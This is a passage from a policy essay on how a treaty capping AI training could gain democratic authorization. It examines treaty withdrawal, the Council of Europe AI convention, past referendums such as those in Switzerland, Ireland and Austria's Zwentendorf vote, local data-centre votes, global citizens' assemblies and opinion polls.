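Many legislatures that must approve a treaty have no clear say over leaving it. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) reports that the list included the UN's climate convention and its scientific panel on climate change. The Senate had approved the climate convention in 1992. The order, the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), relies on the president's authority under the Constitution and existing laws, not on a new vote in Congress.

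For UN entities, withdrawal means that American agencies stop taking part in them or funding them, according to *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026), from the tax research organization IBFD. A president could do much the same to the model treaty, although it has no withdrawal clause. The government could stop paying its share and refuse to admit inspectors. This would violate the treaty, but the other members might be unable to do much about it.

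Congress could make withdrawal harder. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites Bradley and Goldsmith's view that presidents may withdraw from a treaty on their own when Congress is silent, but that their authority would be much less certain if Congress had forbidden withdrawal. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Courts in other countries have sometimes required a parliamentary vote even without such a law. In 2017 Britain's Supreme Court held that ministers needed an act of Parliament to begin leaving the EU, because leaving would change domestic law. A South African court ruled the same year that the government could not withdraw from the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval.

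An elected president has some authorization to leave a treaty, especially after campaigning on leaving. But if the cap needed a legislature's approval because it affects everyone, lifting it should need approval for the same reason. Requiring a vote both to join and to leave would also make the promise more valuable to other countries, which might otherwise expect it to last only until the next American election.

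### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, shows that a government can sign a treaty without being bound by it. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

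The convention needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, it takes effect at the start of the first month after a three-month wait. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more states had ratified the day after that list, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

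The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This was a public vote by elected members, who could have refused. But they accepted few new duties. In a declaration attached to its ratification, the EU said it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which Parliament had already passed in 2024.

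The convention requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and give people ways to complain. It does not limit training compute, require licences, or provide for international inspectors or trade sanctions. It also does not cover national defence or most research on systems that nobody can use yet, so many training runs would fall outside it. Governments can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main obligations to them, while Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures".

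The long wait for ratifications may be due to governments giving the convention low priority rather than to parliaments objecting to it. But legislatures would have to approve much more under the model treaty, including penalties for companies and access for foreign inspectors.

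## Referendums on international commitments

A parliament that approves the model treaty decides for voters who mostly chose it for reasons unrelated to AI. In a referendum, voters decide on the treaty themselves, so nobody has to infer their consent from their choice of party. But they can only vote yes or no, and they may be voting on something other than the treaty.

Some referendums are mandatory, so the state can't join certain kinds of treaty without one. Others are optional and are held only if someone with the power to call one does so. In Austria, a majority of the lower house can put a law to a referendum, according to Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung*, so a government with a majority there usually decides whether one is held. In other countries, a petition is enough to trigger a referendum.

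A binding referendum settles the matter in law, while an advisory one leaves the decision with the government or parliament. The difference can be small in practice. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU was advisory, but Parliament implemented the result.

Most treaty referendums come after signature, when voters can read the text but can't change it. A vote held before negotiations can only approve a general aim, because there is no text yet. British voters chose to leave the EU before anyone had agreed the terms, and politicians then argued for years about which terms voters had chosen.

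### Switzerland's two majorities

Switzerland has the most developed rules. Article 140 of its constitution, reproduced in International IDEA's *Issues in relation to which referendums are mandatory at the national level*, requires a referendum before the country joins an organization for collective security or a supranational community. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *mandatory referendum* lists the same two categories. Approval requires a double majority, of voters nationwide and of the 26 cantons, or member states. Six cantons have half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes.

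Other important treaties go to a vote only if 50,000 citizens or eight cantons request one within 100 days, and then a majority of voters is enough. This rule applies to treaties that a state can't leave, that involve joining an international organization, or that require new federal laws. The model treaty fits all three descriptions. It would probably not need the cantons' approval, because members enact the cap themselves and the authority doesn't make law for individuals directly. Parliament could still ask for majorities of both voters and cantons, as it did in 1992 for an agreement on joining the European single market. Voters rejected the agreement by 50.3% to 49.7%.

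In March 1986 the Swiss government asked voters to approve joining the United Nations. Turnout was 51%, and 75.7% of voters and every canton rejected the proposal. Many feared for the country's neutrality. The government accepted the result, but in 1990 it chose to apply the UN's sanctions against Iraq, so Switzerland was following rules it had no vote on. A country that rejected the model treaty but needed imported chips might end up in the same position.

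Citizens who favoured membership later collected enough signatures for a second vote, in March 2002. This time 54.6% voted yes on a turnout of 58%, and the cantons approved by 12 votes to 11. If one more canton had voted no, the proposal would have failed despite winning a majority of voters.

### What governments did after a refusal

Every EU member must ratify an EU treaty, so one country's refusal stops it for everyone. Denmark's constitution requires a referendum on handing powers to an international body unless five sixths of parliament agree. Ireland votes on major EU treaties because its Supreme Court ruled in 1987, in a case brought by the economist Raymond Crotty, that they may require a constitutional amendment. The 2016 Dutch vote on the EU's association agreement with Ukraine was advisory, and citizens forced it by petition.

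| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, June 1992 | Join the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU and planned its currency | 83% | 50.7% no |
| Denmark, May 1993 | Join it with four exemptions | 87% | 56.7% yes |
| Ireland, June 2001 | Amend the constitution to ratify the Nice Treaty, which prepared the EU for new members | 35% | 53.9% no |
| Ireland, October 2002 | The same, with a bar on joining an EU common defence | 50% | 62.9% yes |
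| Ireland, June 2008 | Amend the constitution to ratify the Lisbon Treaty, which reformed EU institutions | 53% | 53.4% no |
| Ireland, October 2009 | The same, after guarantees from other members | 59% | 67.1% yes |
| Netherlands, April 2016 | Approve the law ratifying the EU's association agreement with Ukraine | 32% | 61.0% no |

Of the governments whose voters rejected a treaty, Denmark's won the largest concessions. Other EU members exempted the country from the single currency, common defence, EU citizenship and parts of cooperation on justice. Denmark still has its own currency, and it joined the EU's defence policy only after voters approved this in 2022.

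Ireland won smaller concessions after its voters rejected the Nice and Lisbon treaties, and the text of neither treaty changed. After the Nice vote, EU leaders declared that the treaty did not affect Irish neutrality. After the Lisbon vote, they gave guarantees on neutrality, tax and abortion, and agreed that every country would keep a member of the European Commission, an arrangement the treaty had been due to end.

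The Dutch government did not hold a second vote. It obtained a decision from EU leaders that the agreement gave Ukraine no right to join the EU and no military guarantee. Parliament then approved the agreement in 2017 and abolished this kind of referendum a year later.

### Whether a second vote respects the first

Critics say that governments repeat a referendum until they get the answer they want. They are partly right, since governments rarely ask again after a yes. But voters can change their minds, and a rule against asking twice would let the voters who rejected UN membership in 1986 keep Switzerland out forever. Few people think the 2002 vote to join was a trick, since it came 16 years later, after the Cold War had ended, and citizens had asked for it.

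A quick second vote is easier to defend if the government has changed something that voters objected to, and if it would accept another refusal. Denmark's second vote on Maastricht clearly met the first condition. Ireland's second vote on Lisbon also met it, though less clearly, because a financial crisis had also made voters more anxious about their place in Europe. The Irish government changed little of substance before the second vote on Nice, but many more people voted. The no vote barely changed, from about 529,000 to 535,000, while the yes vote doubled to 906,000, which suggests that the first result had reflected low turnout as much as public opinion.

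The Dutch case looks worst, even though the advisory vote left parliament free to decide and only about a fifth of the electorate had voted no. The government let people vote on an agreement that the EU was already provisionally applying in large part, then ratified it with an explanation attached. The explanation answered some objections, but voters had no chance to say whether it was enough.

Exemptions would be a poor remedy for the model treaty. Denmark could keep its currency without stopping other countries from adopting the euro, but exempting a country with a leading AI developer from the cap would defeat the treaty's purpose. Negotiators could offer that country compensation or a later starting date instead. They should also address the imbalance between a no vote, which could be followed by another vote within a year, and a yes vote, which would be permanent without a withdrawal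 clause. Renewal every ten years would let a country that had voted yes vote again.

### What voters decide by

Political scientists disagree about whether treaty referendums measure voters' views of the treaty. Mark Franklin, Michael Marsh and Lauren McLaren argued in "Uncorking the Bottle" (1994) that people largely used the Maastricht referendums to judge their national government. If so, an unpopular government could lose a referendum on an AI treaty that most voters would otherwise accept.

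The Irish votes on Nice gave researchers a good test, because the same country voted twice on the same treaty. John Garry, Marsh and Richard Sinnott (2005) found that in both referendums, attitudes to European issues predicted people's votes better than attitudes to the government did. The issues mattered more in the second referendum, which had a more intense campaign, and views on admitting new members, the treaty's main purpose, became a much stronger predictor. Sara Hobolt's *Europe in Question* (2009) similarly found that better-informed voters rely more on their views of the issue. In an EU survey taken just after the first Lisbon vote, however, the most common reason for voting no, given by 22% of no voters, was not knowing enough about the treaty.

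Voters also think about what other countries will do if they refuse. "Noncooperation by Popular Vote" (Stefanie Walter, Elias Dinas, Ignacio Jurado and Nikitas Konstantinidis, 2018) analysed a survey of Greek voters from the day before the July 2015 referendum on the terms of an international bailout. Those who thought a no vote would force Greece out of the euro were much more likely to vote yes than those who expected new negotiations. People may partly have believed whatever made their preferred vote look safe. But the study also found that the closure of Greek banks a week earlier made voters more pessimistic about the consequences of a no vote and increased support for the creditors' terms.

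The no side still won, with 61% on a turnout of 62.5%. Eight days later the Greek government accepted another bailout with harsh conditions. Voters had rejected one set of terms but had no power over what the creditors would offer next.

Either result of a referendum on the model treaty is harder to interpret when votes depend on what people expect to follow a refusal. If they expect to lose their chip supply, a yes vote is only weak evidence that they approve of the cap, as is a small state's signature under the same pressure. A no vote isn't evidence that people oppose the cap if they expect a better offer. Chip-producing countries could make the vote more informative by stating beforehand exactly what would follow a refusal, and by keeping hospitals and banks supplied whatever the result.

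### Zwentendorf

The nearest precedent for a direct vote on limiting AI is Austria's referendum of 5 November 1978 on its first nuclear power plant, which had already been built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Austrians voted on a law that parliament had passed on the peaceful use of nuclear energy and the start of operations at the plant, according to Stadtamt Pregarten's *Volksabstimmungen* (2020). The interior minister announced 1,606,308 votes against and 1,576,839 in favour, according to *the year 1978*, a page on the plant's website. That is 50.5% to 49.5%, on a turnout of 64%.

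Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for opening the plant. When the conservatives declined, citing unsettled safety questions, Kreisky turned to a referendum, which he had previously rejected, as Bayer recounts in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*. Herbert Gottweis, in Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998), also writes that the Social Democrats called the vote because they would otherwise have had to open the plant alone.

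Polls had predicted a clear yes. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. According to *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983), the campaign became in part a contest between government and opposition, and the result was a defeat for the ruling party, the trade unions and the employers' associations. Bayer considers the People's Party the most important factor. It told its supporters to follow their consciences, and many of its voters who favoured nuclear power stayed at home.

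But party loyalty doesn't fully explain the result, because opposition was also stronger in farming areas and near nuclear sites, including foreign ones. In Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost province, 84% voted no. People there had no vote on a plant planned a few kilometres away in Switzerland, so they had spent years fighting it, including with a demonstration of about 20,000 people.

In December 1978 Austria's parliament unanimously banned nuclear power. It could have repealed that law by an ordinary majority, but both main parties said that only another referendum could reverse the decision. Public opinion moved towards opening the plant, and in March 1985 the Social Democrats failed to arrange a second vote. The owners agreed to liquidate the company the same month, after total costs of 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion (*after the referendum*, also on the plant's website).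 The Chernobyl disaster ended the debate a year later, and the constitution now forbids operating a nuclear plant (Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*).

A margin of fewer than 30,000 votes stopped a finished plant, and politicians treated the result as harder to undo than their own laws. Being hard to undo is a strength if the limit is right, but it could be a serious fault in a limit on AI, since the evidence about the danger may change within a few years.

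Swiss voters have dealt with this problem by choosing temporary limits. In September 1990 they approved a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants with 54.5% of the vote, and on the same day rejected giving up nuclear power altogether. In 2005 they approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The ban allowed research to continue, and parliament has extended it several times. A vote on pausing large training runs for a fixed period would resemble these Swiss votes more than Austria's.

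All these votes concerned what people would permit in their own country. Austria could reject the Zwentendorf nuclear plant regardless of what its neighbours built. A national ban on large training runs, however, would leave people exposed to models trained abroad, so an AI limit needs many electorates to agree.

### Twenty votes on one treaty

If 20 countries each held a referendum on the model treaty, and each had a 90% chance of approving it, the chance that all 20 would approve it would be about 12% (0.9^20), assuming the results were independent. For an even chance of unanimous approval, each country would need to be about 97% likely to approve.

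The treaty's rule for entry into force greatly affects its chance of taking effect. If 18 of 20 approvals are enough, the treaty can take effect despite two refusals, so its chance is the sum of the chances of exactly 18, 19 and 20 approvals.

| Approvals needed | Each country 90% likely to approve | Each country 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12% | 1% |
| 18 | 68% | 21% |
| 16 | 96% | 63% |
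| 15 | 99% | 80% |
| 15, including two named countries | 80% | 55% |

The last row is the most realistic for AI, because the treaty would achieve little without the United States and China. With a low threshold, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the countries whose participation is essential.

Second votes matter almost as much as thresholds. If every country that refused could vote again, with the same 90% chance of approval, the probability of all 20 eventually approving would rise from 12% to 82%. This helps explain why the EU, which needs unanimity, has relied on second votes.

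Referendum results in different countries aren't independent. A refusal in one country can encourage campaigners in the next, and an AI accident could shift opinion in every electorate at once. If the votes were perfectly correlated, the chance of 20 approvals would be the same as the chance of one, 90%. The calculation also ignores that negotiators would adjust the text to what they thought voters would accept, as they do for a parliament.

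### Costs to others, delay and unfree votes

In 2008 about 862,000 Irish voters delayed a treaty for 27 countries with nearly 500 million people. They could do this because the treaty required unanimous ratification, and a lower threshold would have removed that power. For AI, a lower threshold would solve only part of the problem. Whether voters in a country with a leading developer accepted or rejected the cap, people elsewhere would live with the consequences without having had a vote, like the people of Vorarlberg. A national referendum can authorize a limit on that country's developers, but it can't show that people in other countries agree.

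The United States, where a referendum would matter most, may not hold one. It has never held a national referendum, and its constitution has no procedure for one.

Referendums also take time. The Maastricht, Nice and Lisbon treaties each took about two years from signature to entry into force, including the repeated votes. AI developers could train several generations of models in that time. Governments could apply the cap provisionally until the votes were over, with a fixed end date so that a no vote would have some effect. The EU-Ukraine association agreement had no such date, and its provisional application continued after Dutch voters rejected it in 2016.

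In an unfree state, even a very large majority in a referendum may provide little popular authorization. In November 2024, 90.6% of voters in Qatar approved a reform that ended elections to its legislature, weeks after the emir announced the referendum. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) cites this vote as an "instant plebiscite" with no time for public debate. A yes vote, like silence, is evidence of consent only where people can object safely, and a country where people can safely campaign against the government is already close to having free elections. A referendum therefore can't do much to make up for a lack of free elections.

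### Altman on campaigns run with AI

David Altman, a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thinks AI will weaken referendums that citizens start themselves in democracies, such as the Swiss optional referendum. These votes have been fairly rare because someone has to draft a sound legal text, collect a large number of signatures and pay for a campaign. He argues that AI makes each step cheaper because it can write the text, find the people most likely to sign, and produce a different message for every voter.

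Altman values these votes as "safety valves" that let people object between elections, but thinks they work only when voters hear competing arguments and civil society is strong. If each voter sees a campaign that no one else sees, there is no common debate. Unions and community groups can't keep up with thousands of fake supporters online, and the losers may doubt that the result was genuine. He proposes labels on AI-generated political material, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, independent audits, and a mandatory debate period before the vote.

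Much of this is prediction. His main example is an imaginary referendum in 2029, and he says only that a fabricated recording "potentially" swayed Slovakia's 2023 election. But the danger would be greater in a vote on AI itself, because the companies facing the cap make the tools that both sides would use to campaign. His debate period would help voters but delay the vote, which is a real drawback if the threat from AI is urgent.

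### Local ballots on AI

No national electorate appears to have voted on a limit on advanced AI. The votes so far have been local, mostly American, and about data centres. In April 2026 Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of about 12,000 people, restricted new AI data centres in what Common Dreams (2026) called a first-of-its-kind referendum, by a margin of roughly two to one according to *Voters Oppose Data Centers in Pioneering Referendum* (2026). Future projects that want large local tax breaks will need voters' approval, but the measure doesn't affect the $15 billion campus already planned there for OpenAI and Oracle. In June more than 100 residents of Bloomington, Illinois, voted unanimously at a township meeting for a moratorium on large data centres (WGLT, 2026). People can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use or noise, so these results are weak evidence of whether they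 would support a cap on training.

The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, has addressed a subject closer to that of the model treaty, though residents haven't voted on the matter. In June the council voted 9–0 for a resolution calling for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence until the technology is guaranteed to align with human values (Bloomington City Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 4 November it voted 7–0, with two members absent, for an ordinance that bans distributing or deploying artificial superintelligence within the city. The city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026).

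Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and a city can hardly keep it out alone. Supporters of the ban mainly hoped to prompt action elsewhere (Sandweiss, 2026, *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*). Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the ordinance on 19 November. She worried about the local research economy, doubted the city's legal authority, and asked how it could enforce the ban without monitoring private digital activity (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). The council needed six of its nine votes to override her, and could try from 2 December. The sponsor, Dave Rollo, said he still hoped to work with her on a version she would sign.

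## A global citizens' assembly or a worldwide vote

In a national referendum, the people of one country vote on the model treaty, and their own state counts the votes. Some reformers would rather consult all of humanity. They have proposed a vote of every adult, an elected world parliament, an assembly chosen by lottery, and a mass consultation through chatbots. All of these would have to reach the three quarters of humanity whose governments might not let them answer freely.

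### A vote of every adult

Nobody has ever held a worldwide vote. The main obstacle is that each government would normally run the polling stations on its own territory, and some would invent the result. Size is a lesser obstacle. India's 2024 election had 968 million registered voters and took six weeks, and a vote of the world's nearly six billion adults would be about six times as large.

Suppose turnout is the same everywhere, voters in democracies, who are 26% of the total by V-Dem's count, reject the cap by 70% to 30%, and autocratic governments report that 90% of their voters approved it. The worldwide result would then be 74% in favour, even though the people who could vote freely rejected the cap. Counting only the free votes would solve this problem but give most of humanity no say.

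People who lose a national election share a legislature with the winners and can try again in a few years. If the world approved the cap and Canadians voted heavily against it, they would have no shared legislature in which to reopen the matter, even if the count were honest.

### An elected world parliament

A parliament could debate the cap and change it later, and voters could remove members who chose badly. In *The Age of Consent* (2003), the British writer George Monbiot proposed a world parliament of 600 members, each representing ten million people. At today's population it would need about 820 members, of whom India would elect 146 and Canada four. About half of the UN's members have fewer than ten million people, so they would have to share representatives or receive extra weight. The European Parliament gives small countries extra weight. Malta has six seats, so a Maltese vote counts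 about nine times as much as a German one.

If every country took part in a world parliament, most of the seats would go to countries without free elections. The international lawyers Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss suggested in 2001 that 20 to 30 countries could found a parliament by treaty and let others join later. If the founders were democracies, its elections would be free, but it would represent only their people, and governments would still have to agree to create it. Establishing an elected parliament might also take a long time. The European Parliament began in 1952 as an assembly of national legislators, and voters first elected it directly in 1979.

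### Drawing a thousand people by lot

The members of a citizens' assembly are selected by lot, or sortition, without an election. Organizers invite people at random and choose among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear experts, discuss the question and vote on recommendations.

In an assembly of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to population, India would have about 178 members, China about 172, the United States 42, Nigeria 29 and Canada five. Iceland would have roughly a 5% chance of having a member. About 740 members would come from countries that V-Dem classifies as autocracies.

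A perfectly random sample of this size would usually match world opinion to within about three percentage points. It would include only five Canadians, too few to reveal much about opinion in Canada. The three-point margin assumes that everyone invited takes part, but in practice most people decline.

### Members who cannot speak freely

Only the Chinese state has a full list of the country's residents, so the government could stop organizers from sending invitations, or it could supply loyal volunteers. Residents who did join the assembly might expect to be punished for contradicting official policy.

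There is good evidence that such fear changes people's answers. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured support for the Chinese Communist Party with a list experiment, in which one group of respondents sees several harmless statements and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one. People report only how many statements they agree with, which hides their individual views, but the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share agree with the sensitive statement. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Party. The list experiment put support between 50% and 70%, and true support may be lower still.

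A survey can hide individual answers, but members of an assembly have to argue with each other. Organizers could publish only the overall result of secret ballots, read out written arguments without saying who wrote them, and let members use false names. They could also hold the sessions abroad, though members' families would still be at home. Emigrants could speak more freely, but people who left a country often differ from those who stayed.

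If these protections failed, the damage would be large. For example, if all 172 Chinese members felt obliged to vote against a proposal, it would need the support of more than 60% of the other members to win a majority.

### What the trials achieved

The nearest thing to a worldwide assembly so far is the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, which had 100 members. Organizers used a lottery weighted by population density to choose places on a map, and organizations near each place recruited candidates. A second lottery picked the final members so that together they roughly matched the world's population. They met online for 68 hours with interpreters and presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Governments had no obligation to respond to it, and an evaluation led by the political scientist Nicole Curato found that it had little influence on the negotiations.

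Meta has held larger forums. In 2022, it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in its virtual reality products, according to Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants from several countries. Participants discussed the questions in small groups online. Meta chose the subjects and was free to ignore the participants' answers. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the 2022 forum, but in 2025 its associate director, Siu, still objected in *Let the Public Govern AI* that small groups often decide the rules for AI behind closed doors, and gave Meta's internal guidelines as an example.

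The best documented assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how its organizers recruited members:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 |
| Answered the survey | 734 |
| Volunteered for all four days | 177 |
| Took part | 40 |

Only about 2.5% of the people invited were willing to come. Volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a university-level education (49% against 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the right (7% against 11%). The organizers partly corrected this with a weighted lottery. But weighting only corrects for traits the organizers measure, and people who spend two weekends discussing AI may differ from other people in unmeasured ways.

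The 40 members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. None would cap training. The organizers, a university centre, offered the proposals as a basis for further discussion, and no public authority had promised to adopt them.

Governments have run or hosted assemblies on narrower questions. In 2024 Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used deepfakes. Tang, then the digital minister, recalls that 447 people deliberated at tables of ten, where each had to convince the other nine before an idea could advance. Taiwan passed a law that July requiring large platforms to verify advertisers. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents drawn by lot approved 35 recommendations on how their local government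 should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

Taiwan's assembly probably had more effect than the global one because the question came from a government that could act on the answer. A global assembly on AI has no such government behind it. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI is trying to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, and in July it published recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue.

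### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would prefer a process of several years, with meetings in as many countries as possible leading to a global citizens' assembly. She has long supported the idea, including in the article *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). By August 2026 she thought there might not be enough time for such a process, so she proposed three tiers that run at different speeds.

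In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution for AI and show where regions disagree. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems facilitating. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* points out that California already runs something similar on AI and work. The third tier would consist of local and national assemblies, referendums where possible, and a final global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

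The chatbot consultation is technically feasible. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its own users in 159 countries within a week. But a large sample can still be badly biased. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received about 2.4 million replies to a postal poll and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the election, which he won with 61% of the vote. Chatbot users are also self-selected, like the signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, the three services Landemore mentions, are not officially available in mainland China, so about a sixth of humanity would be missing unless Chinese companies ran their own consultation.

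The companies would also control the questions and the summary, even though the answers might lead to limits on their business. Landemore acknowledges much of this. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. As a partial remedy, she proposes having several models debate the draft so that critics can trace their disagreements.

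Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but says that early democratic constitutions excluded women and people later amended them instead of scrapping them. The comparison supports keeping a draft that can be improved. It doesn't show that the draft would have authority over the people it left out, just as those constitutions lacked women's consent when men wrote them.

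Landemore expects the finished constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. But 48 governments voted for that declaration in the General Assembly in 1948, and a text from chatbot users would not have this support. She also suggests that countries refusing to take part could be shut out of preferential arrangements for chips and computing power. The constitution would then put the same kind of pressure on small states as the model treaty does, and it would need much better authorization than a statement of principles does.

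### An assembly as a witness between rivals

In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed that an assembly could instead give rivals the assurance they need before slowing down together. A week earlier, Tang had argued in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that with voluntary pledges alone, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead.

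Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Amodei's September proposal includes outside evaluators, whom OpenAI has also promised to admit. Landemore and Tang don't think these evaluators are enough, because the companies engage them and they apply the companies' own risk thresholds, so they can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

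They are right that a company shouldn't choose the standard by which outsiders judge it. But a thousand people drawn by lot could not inspect a data centre themselves. Members would have to rely on technical inspectors, question them, and decide whether the evidence was convincing, much as a jury does with expert witnesses. Governments might also distrust the result. The US government could suspect the 172 Chinese members of following orders, and the Chinese government could suspect whoever organized the assembly.

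Rival states have also verified arms limits without a global assembly. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. An assembly would probably be more useful for judging whether an AI limit was acceptable to people whom neither the American nor the Chinese government represents than for checking whether those two countries were respecting it.

### Lafont's objection

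The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the main objection to giving such assemblies power in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Members are drawn by lot, so the people they would bind did not choose them and can't remove them. If an assembly set the cap, a researcher in Toronto would have to obey strangers whose reasoning she may not share, which Lafont calls blind deference.

Defenders of assemblies usually answer that the members resemble the public, so their decision is the one the public would make if it had time to study the question. Lafont thinks this answer combines two incompatible claims. The members may share the public's opinions before they deliberate, but deliberation is supposed to change their opinions, and once it has, they no longer resemble a public that hasn't deliberated.

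In the Swiss assembly, for example, members on average reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, a statistically significant change, but people outside the assembly had not changed their minds. Members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or the organizers may have influenced them. The organizers' own professor gave the opening lecture, although members rated the organizers' neutrality very highly.

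Brennan and Freiman object in *Demographic Tokenism in Lottocracy* that a lottery gives political power to very few people, even if those people match the population's demographics. In a global assembly of 1,000, about one person in eight million would have a seat. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay less attention to such temporary groups and more to lasting publics. This matters for a treaty because an assembly disbands after making its recommendations, while a party or union can keep pressing a government to carry them out.

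Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that citizens could authorize the procedure for choosing an assembly instead of its individual members. If a majority voted to let an assembly drawn by lot decide certain questions, its members would have a mandate, and everyone would have had an equal chance to serve. This works fairly well within a democracy, but a global assembly would require a worldwide vote, which nobody can yet hold fairly.

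Lafont's objection also applies to many of the model treaty's delegates. People in China would have chosen neither the members of a global assembly nor their government's delegate on the council. If the assembly's members could speak safely, their views would probably be better evidence than the delegate's of what people in China think, but that would not give the assembly a mandate to decide for people there.

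### Advice, bounds and review

Lafont would still use citizens' assemblies to challenge laws that the public opposes, to warn people about issues they have overlooked, and to prepare public debate on new issues. The public or its representatives would make the decisions.

Ireland has used an assembly in this way. In 2017, 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, and the next year 66% of voters approved the necessary constitutional change. In France, by contrast, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. An advisory body can easily end up with little influence unless officials have to respond to its proposals.

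An assembly's tasks should also depend on what its members can reasonably judge. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. They are also too slow to handle emergencies, but they could decide in advance what officials may do in one.

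For the model treaty, an assembly could recommend the range within which the council sets the cap and how long the council may halt a training run before presenting evidence. Every few years it could also review a sample of refused licences. The council would have to reply publicly, and any change to the treaty would still go to national parliaments. Lafont's objection would mostly no longer apply, because no one would have to obey the assembly. The assembly would make the council better informed and easier to criticize, but the council would still need another source of authority.

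An assembly could also bind a company that agreed to it. Democracy Without Borders describes a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to replace OpenAI's appointed board members with a global citizens' assembly, or to add such an assembly to the existing board. The assembly would not need a worldwide mandate, because OpenAI can accept limits on itself, but it would not restrain OpenAI's competitors.

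### What an opinion poll can authorize

Opinion polls are the cheapest way to ask people without going through their governments. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The share of American adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, partly because each poll worded the question differently. In one of the autumn polls, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The Trump administration has nevertheless rejected calls for a slowdown.

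These results are good evidence against any claim that Americans want AI companies to move as fast as possible, but they don't amount to popular authorization of the model treaty. Someone who says that AI is moving too fast hasn't said how much to slow it, who should slow it or what they would give up in return. Respondents also know that their answers decide nothing, so they have little reason to study the question first. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, likewise treats polls as only broad indicators of how people might judge different proposals.

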